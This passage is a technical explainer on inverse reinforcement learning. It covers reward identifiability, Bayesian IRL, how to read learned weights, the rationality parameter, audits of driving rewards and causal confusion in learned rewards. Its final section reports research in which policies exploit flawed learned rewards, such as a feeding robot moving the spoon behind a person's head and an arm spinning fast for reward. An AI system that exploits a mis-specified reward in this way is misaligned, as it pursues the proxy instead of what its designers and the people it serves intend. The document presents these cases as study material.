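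Σ γᵗ[γv(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)] = γᵀv(s_T) − v(s₀).

Everything between the start and the end cancels. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts a 1999 proof by Ng and others that such additions never change which policies are best.

In the coffee example, suppose some routes leave the kitchen by a west door and go through a corridor. A new reward adds 5 points for going through the west door and subtracts 5 for walking from the corridor to the desk. Without discounting, every route has the same total as before, so the new reward fits the person's choices exactly as well as the old one. But it makes the person appear to like the west door. If a builder then moves the desk so that the west door leads straight to it, the robot gets the 5 points without the later deduction.

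Cao and colleagues worked out the full set of rewards that are consistent with a known policy π. They assume an expert who maximises reward plus λ times the entropy of the action probabilities, where λ is the temperature 1/β. For any function v over states, exactly one reward produces the policy π and has v as its value function, meaning that v(s) is the total the expert can expect from state s onwards:

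f(s,a) = λ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′),

where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving to s′. The policy gives no information about v, so the observer can choose it freely. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries and the policy supplies n(k − 1) independent numbers, which leaves n undetermined. In a grid of 100 cells with four moves, perfect knowledge of the policy fixes 300 of the 400 entries.

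The policy shows how the expert compares actions within a state, but not how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from the states it leads to. Economists have the same difficulty with dynamic discrete choice, a model of decisions over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that this model and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning are the same. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning assumes people vary their actions because they value entropy, while dynamic discrete choice assumes private random shocks change which option is most attractive each time. Both assumptions lead to the same choices, so an observer can't tell them apart.

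Knowing the reward of one action in each state removes the freedom in v, because the formula above becomes n equations in the n unknown values of v, with one solution. Recent work also uses a rule to select a reward from the consistent set. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares criterion, which gives a definite target to estimate despite shaping. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from the same closed-form set and favors simple rewards, either sparse or of low rank. Each rule produces one answer, but the designer chooses the rule and the demonstrations can't confirm that choice.

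### Two experts in different environments

Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two experts who share a reward identify it up to an added constant if the experts have different discount factors or face sufficiently different transition probabilities. The west door shows why different discount factors help. A second person, who values a point at the next step at half a point now, would count the 5 points at the door in full and the later charge as 2.5, so routes through that door would gain 2.5 points. If this person's choices show no added preference for the west door, the observer can rule the bonus out.

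Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into a test that a computer can run. For linear rewards, write one equation per expert for every state and action:

w·φ(s,a) + γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) − v₁(s) = λ ln π₁(a|s)

w·φ(s,a) + γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′) − v₂(s) = λ ln π₂(a|s)

The unknowns are the d weights and the two value functions, 2n + d numbers in all. The weights are unique if the coefficient matrix has rank 2n + d, meaning that all its columns are linearly independent. If some weighting of the features gives the same number for every state and action, the rank is at most 2n + d − 1, and the observer can identify the reward only up to a constant. The test uses the transition probabilities, the discount factors and the features, but not the demonstrations, so a designer can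 run it before collecting any.

Rolland and colleagues applied the test to an economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest. Its 400 states combine 20 levels of capital with 20 levels of productivity, and productivity changes at random whatever the firm does. When the reward could be any function of state and action, the rank for two firms facing different randomness was 552, below the 799 needed. When they restricted the reward to three features (sales, remaining capital and investment), the rank was 803, exactly 2 × 400 + 3, and the method recovered the true weights of 1, 1 and −1.

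The unrestricted reward failed because productivity is what Rolland and colleagues call an exogenous variable, meaning the agent's actions don't affect it. They prove that no number of experts is enough to identify an unrestricted reward when such a variable is present. For example, a bonus on rainy days would not change a robot's behavior, because the robot can't make it rain.

This ambiguity may be harmless. In a grid with random wind, Rolland and colleagues recovered a wrong reward from four experts, yet the policy trained on it was the best one under a new pattern of wind. Their second rank test checks whether every reward consistent with the observed experts leads to the best policy in a particular new environment. Skalse and others (2022), in a paper on "partial identifiability", also study which changes to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*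 (2026) gives up exact recovery for linear rewards in games and looks for a reward that induces approximately the same responses as the true one. Even that weaker aim can fail if the observer has seen only one pair of strategies.

### The price of a short feature list

Limiting the reward to a short list of features rules out most choices of v. The 5 points at the west door can't appear in a reward made only of length and seconds near a person, because neither feature records doors. The weights of a linear reward remain ambiguous only if some combination of the features behaves like a shaping term or a constant, as "progress towards the desk" does. To limit the reward this way, the designer has to assume that nothing outside the list matters to the expert.

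If the assumption is wrong, there may be no reward of the chosen form that explains the expert's behavior. Cao and colleagues show this for rewards that depend only on the state. Such a reward must satisfy one equation for each pair of state and action but has only one unknown per state, so a policy picked at random will usually violate some of the equations. The maximum-entropy fit still returns weights then. According to Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's analysis, with enough data the fit approaches whichever distribution the features can express that is closest to the expert's, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution predicts another.

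Suppose route D was open all along, and the person avoided it because it passes a library, which neither feature records. The trips are the same, with frequencies 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, but the fit must now account for D never being chosen. It returns a = 0.950 and b = 1.057, compared with 0.687 and 0.824 without D, and the trade-off rate falls from 1.2 to 1.11 m per second. The library has changed the weights on length and time near people, though it has nothing to do with either. The fit also predicts that the person takes D on 15% of trips. The average length and the average time near people still match exactly, so checking the averages would not expose the mistake. Ziebart and colleagues made a similar choice about which alternatives to count in the taxi study, where they normalised over a fixed class of reasonably good paths to save computing time.

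A missing feature can also reverse a weight's sign. If D is closed and the person likes variety, the frequencies might be 2/5 for A, 1/5 for B and 2/5 for C. The only weights that fit these frequencies exactly are a = −0.433 and b = −0.520. A designer who took them literally would conclude that the person enjoys long detours and having a robot close by.

### A distribution over weights

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information to justify a single reward function. In their four-state example, a high reward at any one of three states would explain the expert's behavior. Their method therefore returns a posterior, which gives the probability of each candidate reward function given the demonstrations.

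The designer chooses a prior, which is how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations. The method assumes that the expert picks action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(αQ*(s,a)), where Q* is the total reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and α is the rationality coefficient. This is the action-based rule from the taxi comparison. Multiplying the prior by the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the posterior, up to a constant. Ramachandran and Amir described the method for rewards with a separate number for each state, but the same steps apply to weights.

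For a single choice among coffee routes, the action-based rule and the maximum-entropy formula agree. Suppose route D is closed and the prior is flat. After five trips, one by A, three by B and one by C, the weights a = 0.687 and b = 0.824 are only 1.2 times as probable as a = b = 0.4. After fifty trips in the same proportions, they are 7.8 times as probable. Maximum entropy returns the first pair of weights in both cases.

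The posterior has no simple formula in general, so Ramachandran and Amir sample from it. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, moves through a grid of possible rewards. At each step it proposes a neighbouring reward. It always accepts the proposal if it is more probable than the current reward, and otherwise accepts it with a chance equal to the ratio of the two probabilities. It also keeps track of the best policy for the current reward, since a small change in reward usually changes that policy little or not at all. The rewards it visits form a sample from the posterior.

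A designer who needs one answer can take the mean of the sample, which has the smallest expected squared error, or the single most probable reward. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's linear program gives the most probable reward under a Laplace prior, provided the expert's policy is optimal and completely known. Under this prior, most rewards are likely to be close to zero, so Ng and Russell's preference for rewards that are mostly zero is equivalent to a prior belief about rewards. In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the posterior mean came closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's method did, and the policies it produced lost less reward. The test rewards came from a bell-shaped distribution, and the experts were imperfect learners, which violated Ng and Russell's assumption of an optimal expert.

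The posterior mean is also enough for choosing an action. For a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward, so the expected value over the posterior equals the value under the mean reward. In the coffee example, the expected penalty for a route is the mean of a times its length plus the mean of b times its seconds. Ramachandran and Amir prove that the best policy for the mean reward minimizes expected loss.

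The mean is less useful for reading a person's preferences. If the posterior puts half its probability on a high reward at one state and half on a high reward at another, the mean gives both states a middling reward, which fits neither explanation. The mean is also uninformative about shaping. Suppose the designer adds "progress towards the desk" again, with a prior for its weight c that is independent of a and b. Every trip is equally probable under every value of c, so after a million trips the posterior for c is still the prior. If that prior is centred on zero, the mean of c is zero, and the designer has to look at the spread to see that the demonstrations contain no information about c.

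## Does a larger weight mean a more important feature?

Suppose the demonstrations gave the coffee robot weights of a = 1 for length and b = 1 for seconds near people. Equal weights don't mean the features are equally important, because a multiplies metres and b multiplies seconds. Ranking the features by weight can also mislead a designer because of the routes on offer, the normalisation and the person's consistency.

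### Units

If the designer measures the routes in centimetres, their lengths are 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and 1,400. The length weight must then fall to 0.01 to keep the costs the same, and the robot still takes route B. If the designer also records time near people in minutes instead of seconds, the second weight rises to 60. The weights are now 0.01 and 60 instead of 1 and 1, although neither the robot nor the person has changed.

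Real feature lists mix units that have no common scale. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, learned a driving reward from a car's distance from the lane centre, its speed, its heading angle and its smallest distance to another vehicle. Comparing a weight per degree with a weight per metre requires first deciding how many degrees matter as much as one metre.

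Hand-written rewards have the same problem. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined ten published rewards for self-driving cars in detail. The reward for CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point for each metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 2 points when the whole car is on the pavement, and 0.00002 times the collision damage. Knox and colleagues give the damage scale as 0 to 1, so a total wreck is penalised the same as losing 0.02 mm of progress. If damage ran from 0 to 100,000, the same weight would make the penalty for a wreck equal to losing 2 m of progress, which is still far too small.

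### Range

A feature can affect a choice only through its differences between the options. Across the four routes, length varies by 6 m and time near people by 5 seconds. With a = b = 1, length can change the cost by up to 6 and time near people by up to 5, so by this measure length is slightly more important. But the two lowest-cost routes, B and A, differ by 2 m and 3 seconds, so time near people determines which of them has the lower cost. Even with fixed weights, units and routes, the more important feature depends on which routes the designer is comparing.

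In another building, the four routes might be 12, 12.1, 12.2 and 12.3 m long, with 6, 3, 2.5 and 1 seconds near people. With b = 1, the robot takes the last route for any length weight a between 0 and 10. The designer could set a to 0 or multiply it by nine without changing the robot's route.

Range can also make a large weight trivial. Another reward that Knox and colleagues examined gives the car points equal to its speed in km/h every tenth of a second and subtracts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian. The crash weight is 100 times the speed weight, but a car travelling at 60 km/h gains 600 points a second, so it makes up for the crash penalty in a sixth of a second.

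Bıyık and colleagues saw a feature's range change when they moved a physical robot arm to a new scene. Fifteen participants had taught the arm to reach a goal while keeping low and avoiding a box. In one method the robot learned only from five demonstrations, and its reward used the gripper's average distance to the goal, average height above the table and average distance to the box. The test scene had the box closer to the robot. In several cases the arm did not try to reach the goal there, because by the learned weights it would lose more reward by going near the box than it would gain by arriving. The researchers concluded that the method had put too much weight on avoiding the box. The excess presumably did little harm in the training scene, where the arm could reach the goal without coming so close.

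### Normalisation

The overall size of the weights doesn't affect the best behaviour, so researchers set it by convention. Conventions differ, and some also rescale the features. The table shows the coffee robot's weights, written as penalties, under several conventions.

| Convention | Weight on length | Weight on seconds near people |
|---|---|---|
| As first written | 1 | 1 |
| Vector has length 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
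| Weights sum to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Length in cm, weights sum to 1 | 0.0099 | 0.9901 |
| Features divided by their range, weights sum to 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| Features divided by their standard deviation, weights sum to 1 | 0.552 | 0.448 |

The robot takes route B in every row. Dividing by the range removes the units, but it also makes the weights depend on the set of routes. The normalised weights here are in the ratio 6 to 5 because length can change the cost by at most 6 among these routes, and time near people by at most 5. Suppose somebody adds a fifth route, E, which is 40 m long and passes nobody. Its cost is 40, so the robot never takes it. However, the range of length grows from 6 to 30 m and the range of time near people from 5 to 6 seconds, so the normalised weights become 0.833 and 0.167. Length now looks five times as important as time near people.

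A designer who rescales the features again but keeps the old weights will change the robot's behaviour. With the old weights of 6 and 5 and the new ranges, each metre lowers the reward by 6/30 = 0.2 and each second lowers it by 5/6 = 0.83. The trade-off rate rises from 1 to about 4.2 m per second, and the robot switches from B to C. Normalised weights are therefore usable only with the numbers the designer divided by.

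Normalisation can also affect what an algorithm learns when the algorithm applies it during the search. Bıyık and colleagues cap the length of the weight vector at 1 and start by treating every vector within the cap as equally likely. With two features, half of that starting probability falls on vectors whose second weight is larger than the first, ignoring signs. If the coffee designer measures length in metres, there is therefore an even starting chance that a second near a person matters more than a metre of travel. If the designer measures in kilometres, there is an even chance that a second matters more than a kilometre, so changing the unit shifts the starting belief by a factor of a thousand.

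Restricting weights to be non-negative assumes that more of every feature is better. Syed and Schapire do this, and so do Shi and Knox, who start their search with every weight between 0 and 1 but advise a range from −1 to 1 when some weights may be negative. A lonely resident who enjoys the robot's company could have a negative weight on a feature such as "seconds saved near people". With a range from 0 to 1, the learned weight could be close to zero at best, and the designer might think that the resident doesn't care either way.

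### Consistency

The coefficient β in the Boltzmann rule multiplies every weight, so a more consistent person appears to have larger weights. With route D closed, the maximum-entropy fit gave a = 0.687 and b = 0.824 for a person who took A, B and C with frequencies 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. A second person with frequencies 1/11, 9/11 and 1/11 takes B nine times as often as A or C, instead of three times, so ln 9 replaces ln 3 in the two equations of the fit. Since ln 9 is twice ln 3, both penalties double, to 1.373 and 1.648.

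The second person's weights are twice as large as the first's, but the ratio b/a is 1.2 for both people. The larger weights may only mean that the second person makes fewer slips, so a designer can't conclude from them that this person dislikes having robots close by twice as much.

Researchers usually assume a value for β. Bıyık and colleagues set it to 0.02 for demonstrations, and their formula for comparisons has no constant, which is equivalent to β = 1. With β = 0.02, a person picks an option that is better by 1 unit of reward only 50.5% of the time, compared with 73% at β = 1. If the option is better by 100 units, the person picks it 88% of the time even with β = 0.02. Like a weight, a β of 0.02 can't be interpreted on its own, because its effect depends on the size of the rewards, and so on the units of the features.

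If the weights can take any size, assuming the wrong β doesn't change the trade-off rate in a maximum-likelihood fit. For the first person's trips, assuming β = 0.02 would give weights of 34.3 and 41.2, and the rate would still be 1.2 m per second. With the vector's length capped at 1, as in Bıyık and colleagues' set-up, the best fit for these trips is about a = 0.81 and b = 0.59, a rate of only 0.73 m per second. The capped model can't represent such a clear preference for B, so its best fit has the wrong rate and favors B over A by only a small margin. More trips in the same proportions would not correct this. If the assumed β is above about 1.07, the weights that give the right rate are within the cap.

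Setting β too high causes another kind of error when there are few answers. Suppose the true weights are a = b = 1, and a rival candidate has a = 1 and b = 0.5. Under the rival, route A costs 13 and route B costs 13.5. The person is asked to choose between them and picks A by mistake. If the learner assumes β = 1, this answer makes the rival 2.3 times as plausible relative to the truth as before. If it assumes β = 10, the factor is about 22,000.

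Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, proved general versions of this. When a person makes a suboptimal choice, the probability the model gives that choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If the person never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones for any assumed β. They also argue that a higher β concentrates the learner's belief on fewer rewards. They advise erring on the low side when β is unknown. But in the capped coffee fit, a β that was too low distorted the trade-off rate no matter how many trips the learner saw.

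Ghosal and colleagues also measured the damage from a wrong β in simulated grid worlds, where the reward was a weighted sum of features for the colour of each cell. They first gave the simulated person four known rewards to pursue and collected five pieces of feedback on each. Because they knew the weights, they could estimate β from the feedback. They then used the fitted β to learn an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. When the person was very noisy, the default of β = 1 was too high, and the fitted β gave much better results than the default and about the same results as the true β. The default did much less harm when it was too low.

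A study with seven people supported the simulation results. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, using controls that the researchers had made slippery so that demonstrating was hard. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. A single β would have been wrong for at least one kind of feedback.

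Calibration works only if β carries over from the known reward to the unknown one. Ghosal and colleagues tested this with simulated people who had systematic biases. For people who gave too little weight to the future, the fitted β was about the same whatever the reward, and fitting it helped. For people who were too optimistic about what would happen, β varied more between rewards, and fitting it did not help. The researcher also has to get a person to pursue somebody else's goal as if it were their own, which Ghosal and colleagues concede may be difficult. In Merker and colleagues' version of the Boltzmann rule, each feature has its own β, so a person who overlooks a feature can also distort the ratios between the weights.

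### How economists read the same numbers

Economists had met this problem in models of how people choose a car, a brand or a way to get to work. In the standard account, set out in Train's textbook *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, the value of an option to a person is a weighted sum of its measured attributes plus a random term for everything the analyst doesn't observe. If the random terms are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities follow the Boltzmann rule exactly. Analysts can't observe how large the random terms are, so by convention they fix the variance at π²/6, which is the same as setting β to 1. Each estimated coefficient is then the true coefficient divided by the scale of the random terms. As a result, one city's coefficients can be larger than another's only because the analyst measured more of what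 matters to commuters in that city.

*The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models* (Swait and Louviere, 1993) gives a procedure for comparing two groups of people despite this. The analyst fits each group separately, then fits both together with one shared set of coefficients and a single extra number that multiplies the whole set for the second group. If the joint fit is not significantly worse, the groups may have the same preferences and differ only in consistency. A second test checks whether their consistency differs at all. The two coffee drinkers pass the first test perfectly, because the second person's weights are exactly twice the first person's (0.687, 0.824). If the second person's weights had been 1.373 and 0.824, no single multiplier would have worked, and the designer would have evidence that the two people trade off length and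 time near people differently.

For a single group, economists usually report ratios, in which the unknown scale cancels. When one attribute is a price, dividing another coefficient by the price coefficient gives the willingness to pay, such as dollars per hour of travel saved. The trade-off rate b/a is the same kind of ratio, with distance in metres in place of money. If running the robot costs half a cent per metre, a rate of 1.2 m per second is a willingness to pay 0.6 cents for each second that the robot stays away from people. A manager can judge that figure more easily than a weight such as b = 0.824.

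Knox and colleagues propose going further by measuring every outcome of a drive in money from the start, so that the designer can add the features without weights. They were surprised at how many prices already exist. For 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, which puts a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60. Other outcomes, such as breaking a traffic law, are harder to price because they can bring a fine, lost time or imprisonment, which have no obvious common unit. In such cases, the designer still has to choose the trade-off rate, and a price only makes that choice easier to see.

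A ratio of weights is unstable when the weight in the denominator is uncertain and may be small. Suppose that, under the posterior, b is 0.9 and a is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The rate b/a is then either 9 or 1 m per second. Dividing the mean weights gives 1.8 m per second and averaging the two rates gives 5, but the evidence supports neither, so the designer needs to see the spread of the ratio itself. A linear reward also assumes that the rate is the same everywhere. The designer can't learn from trips on routes that differ by at most 6 m whether the person would accept 120 m of extra travel to spare somebody 100 seconds.

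### From weights to acceptable crash rates

Knox and colleagues found a way to turn a whole set of weights into one statement that people can check against their own judgement. It uses three drives: staying parked, arriving safely, and crashing halfway. If the reward ranks them sensibly, with the crash worst and the safe arrival best, there is a probability p of arriving safely at which setting off is exactly as good as staying parked:

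G(parked) = p·G(arrive) + (1 − p)·G(crash),

where G is the total reward for a drive. At that point the car makes p/(1 − p) safe trips for each crash, plus the half trip that ends in the crash, so the distance driven per crash is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip.

A common scale factor or a change of units cancels out of p, so neither can change this distance.

Knox and colleagues checked a reward for crossing intersections that gives 1 point for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. They estimate that staying parked until the time limit scores −1, arriving scores 0.8 and crashing scores −10.1. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same average score when the probability of arriving is 0.835, or about five safe trips for each crash. Each trip is about 20 m long, so under this reward a car that crashes every 0.11 km does as well as one that stays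 parked.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive | Distance per crash at the indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: crashing beats staying parked |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, for driving through crowds | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 1.02 km |

The LeTS-Drive reward looks far more cautious, because its collision penalty is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second, while each tenth of a second subtracts only 0.1. But waiting out the two-minute limit loses 120 points, and about 25 safe trips of 40 m balance one crash. The appendix to the audit gives the crash total as −515.71, which leaves out the speed term. The total in the table includes that term and reproduces the published distance of 1.02 km.

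Knox and colleagues could apply the check to nine of the ten rewards, since collisions appeared to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine scored crashing halfway through a trip above staying parked, although one of these was for a racing video game. The other two were the intersection and LeTS-Drive rewards. Knox and colleagues also estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 from police reports and a study of drink-driving risk. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than theirs. Even the strictest, LeTS-Drive, would favour setting off over staying parked in a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as those teenagers, which implies that the teenagers drive roughly 2,000 km between crashes. For the intersection reward to require driving as safe as the teenagers', its collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points instead of 10.

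These figures depend on assumptions about speeds, trip lengths and time limits. Knox and colleagues had to assume a 1 km trip for several rewards, and the CARLA total for a crash halfway would be about ten times as large on a 10 km trip. They list their assumptions and expect other reasonable choices to leave the qualitative result unchanged. The human benchmark counts only collisions reported to the police, which makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are, but a 2,000-fold gap would remain large even if many minor collisions went unreported.

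A realistic collision penalty can teach the learning algorithm never to move, because a beginner crashes constantly. Knox and colleagues accept this, but instead of keeping the penalty lenient, they recommend starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight during training and raising it to its true value as the car improves. The final weight should describe what people want from a drive, regardless of the car's current skill. In practice, designers often mix up the two. For eight of the papers, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and all eight had written a linear reward and then adjusted its weights or features by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. Their weights therefore partly reflect the difficulties of the particular learning algorithm they used.

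Although the audit covers hand-written rewards, Knox and colleagues suggest the same checks for learned ones. Suppose the coffee robot earns 20 points for a delivery and loses 30 for a spill, with a = b = 1. Delivering by route B scores 20 − 15 = 5, spilling at the desk scores −15 − 30 = −45, and staying in the kitchen scores 0. Setting off and staying have the same expected score when the probability of delivery is p = 0.9, so the robot should set off if it spills fewer than one cup in ten. An office manager who would tolerate only one spill in a hundred can reject these weights without knowing anything about reward functions, and the designer can calculate that the spill penalty must rise from 30 to 480.

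## What do individual weights mean when features vary together?

Suppose the designer adds a third feature to the coffee robot's reward: the number of seconds during which somebody can hear its motor. In this building, that number is always twice the number of seconds the robot spends within 1 m of a person. The cost of a route becomes

cost = a × length + b × seconds near people + c × seconds audible.

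The table gives the costs for three settings of (b, c), all with a = 1. Routes E and F are in a second building. On E, people hear the robot through thin walls although it never comes near them. On F, the robot passes people in a print room where the machines drown out its motor.

| Route | Length (m) | Seconds near people | Seconds audible | Cost, (1.4, 0) | Cost, (0, 0.7) | Cost, (−0.6, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
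| A | 10 | 6 | 12 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 18.4 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 6 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| C | 16 | 1 | 2 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| D | 14 | 2.5 | 5 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| E | 12 | 0 | 6 | 12.0 | 16.2 | 18.0 |
| F | 14 | 2 | 0 | 16.8 | 14.0 | 12.8 |

Each of the first four routes has the same cost in all three settings, because b + 2c = 1.4 in each. No demonstration or comparison from the first building can therefore favour one setting over another, even though the third rewards the robot for being near people. In the second building, the robot takes route E under the first setting and route F under the other two.

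A learning algorithm still returns a single pair of weights. If a gradient search for the maximum-entropy weights starts from zero, each step moves c twice as far as b, because the audible time is always twice as large as the other feature. The search ends at b = 0.28 and c = 0.56, and the robot takes F in the second building. If the designer records audible time in minutes instead of seconds, the same search ends at about b = 1.40 and c = 0.05, and the robot takes E. Deleting the audible feature is equivalent to setting b = 1.4 and c = 0 by hand.

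### Curvature and covariance

In the maximum-entropy model, differentiating the average log-probability L twice gives its curvature:

∂²L/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = −(E[φᵢφⱼ] − E[φᵢ]E[φⱼ]) = −Cov(φᵢ, φⱼ).

The curvature is therefore minus the covariance matrix of the features, Σ, computed over the available trajectories with the model's own probabilities. Moving the weights a small distance t from the best fit in a direction u lowers L by about

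½ t² uᵀΣu = ½ t² Var(u·φ).

Demonstrations determine a combination of weights well only if the matching combination of features varies between trajectories. Here, twice the seconds near people minus the seconds audible is zero on every route, so raising b by 2 and lowering c by 1 does not change the fit.

Real features seldom match perfectly. Suppose the motor on route D is audible for 6 seconds instead of 5, the person's true penalties are a = 1, b = 1.4 and c = 0, and the designer observes 100 trips. For large samples, the estimated weights scatter around the true ones with covariance Σ⁻¹/N, where N is the number of trips. That gives these typical 95% intervals:

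| Quantity | True value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| b, seconds near people | 1.4 | −0.03 to 2.83 |
| c, seconds audible | 0 | −0.60 to 0.60 |
| b + 2c | 1.4 | 0.96 to 1.84 |

Only route D separates the two features, and the person takes it on about 16% of trips. The designer would need about ten times as many trips to estimate b as precisely as b + 2c. A designer who deletes every feature whose interval includes zero would delete both, even though the narrow interval for b + 2c shows that at least one of them matters. The robot would then take route A, which is the shortest and spends the most time near people.

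Statisticians know the same problem in ordinary regression as multicollinearity. A regression predicts a target from a weighted sum of predictors, and the curvature of its squared error is again proportional to their covariance matrix. The variance of one estimated coefficient is

Var(ŵⱼ) = σ² / (n · Var(xⱼ) · (1 − Rⱼ²)),

where σ² is the variance of the errors, n is the number of observations and Rⱼ² is the share of xⱼ's variation that the other predictors explain. With σ² = 1 and the variation computed under the model, the formula also covers the coffee robot. Length and audible time together explain 98.5% of the variation in seconds near people. The interval for b is therefore about eight times as wide as it would be if that feature varied independently. The regression can still predict well as long as the predictors keep moving together, just as all three settings above predict the same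 choices in the first building.

### Large weights on features nobody cares about

More data would eventually separate b from c in the example with route D, but even a precisely estimated weight can mislead a designer who reads it as a sign of what the person cares about. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about models that infer a mental state from brain recordings. In its first example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and a second channel records the distractor alone. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal exactly, so the best weights are 1 and −1, equal in size even though the second channel contains no signal.

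In Haufe and colleagues' second, more extreme example, two conditions differ in the average of channel 1 but not of channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 has 0.04. The best linear classifier gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1, and its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the condition. They warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

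Researchers call a feature like the second channel a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model may need age to correct for the baseline.

A reward can also contain a suppressor. Suppose a person minds the robot's noise, and the designer uses two features, the total sound at a microphone and the sound of the ventilation. The right reward penalises the first and rewards the second by the same amount. Someone reading the weights might conclude that the person enjoys ventilation, but the positive weight only subtracts sound that the robot didn't make. Preferring rewards with few nonzero weights doesn't help, because, as *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out, a sparse model may still need the suppressor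 to perform well.

Haufe and colleagues propose multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. With a single output, this gives each feature a value proportional to its covariance with that output. In their second example, the value for channel 2 is exactly zero. They say the raw weights can be interpreted directly only when the features are uncorrelated.

For the coffee robot, the covariances with cost across the four routes, counted equally, are −0.43 for length, 0.74 for seconds near people and 1.48 for seconds audible. They are the same for all three settings of (b, c), which removes the ambiguity. The covariance for length is negative, even though each metre adds 1 to the cost, because the longer routes in this building mostly keep away from people. The covariances show which features go with high cost on these routes, but the designer still needs the weights to work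 out how the cost changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, as may happen in another building.

### Rewards that pass the test and fail on the task

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) describes a car that learns a reward from a human driver. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the car may learn to reward braking when the light is on, though the light is never the reason for braking.

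Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, measured how much damage such correlations do in simulated tasks with a known true reward. In these tasks, an arm reaches for a target, or a robot feeds a person or scratches an itch. They produced trajectories by mixing random actions into an expert policy at rates from 0 to 100%, and labelled every pair of trajectories according to the true reward. A neural network with two hidden layers learned a reward from these labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained a policy on it.

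| Task | Test accuracy, 52,326 comparisons | Success, 780 comparisons | Success, 7,140 comparisons | Success, 52,326 comparisons | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 5.7% | 43.7% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards predicted held-out comparisons well but still produced poor policies. Poor training doesn't explain the failures, because these policies received higher learned reward than policies trained on the true reward. Adding more comparisons helped considerably only in the feeding task. The test pairs came from the same kind of trajectories as the training pairs, so they had the same correlations and could not reveal the error in the learned rewards. Similarly, all three settings of (b, c) would predict held-out choices in the first building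 equally well.

In the feeding task, most trajectories brought the spoon to the mouth from the front. On those trajectories, the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth varies with the distance between them. The network learned to reward the signed difference, so the robot got more reward for carrying the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the training data contained a slight correlation between the arm's speed of rotation and its reward. The network gave rotation a small positive weight, and the trained arm increased its reward by spinning very fast.

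Tien and colleagues used the term "distractors" for inputs that play no part in the true reward. Removing them greatly improved the policy in the reaching task. It did not help with feeding, because the learned reward misused the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which belongs in the true reward. Deleting irrelevant features therefore can't correct what is learned about a relevant feature when the training data cover only one side of its range.

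These were neural networks, so the numbers don't carry over directly to a reward with three weights. But a linear reward with both signed difference and distance as features would have the coffee robot's problem as long as every spoon stayed in front of the face. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) classes such errors as causal confusion, in which a model learns to rely on a spurious correlation in its training data.

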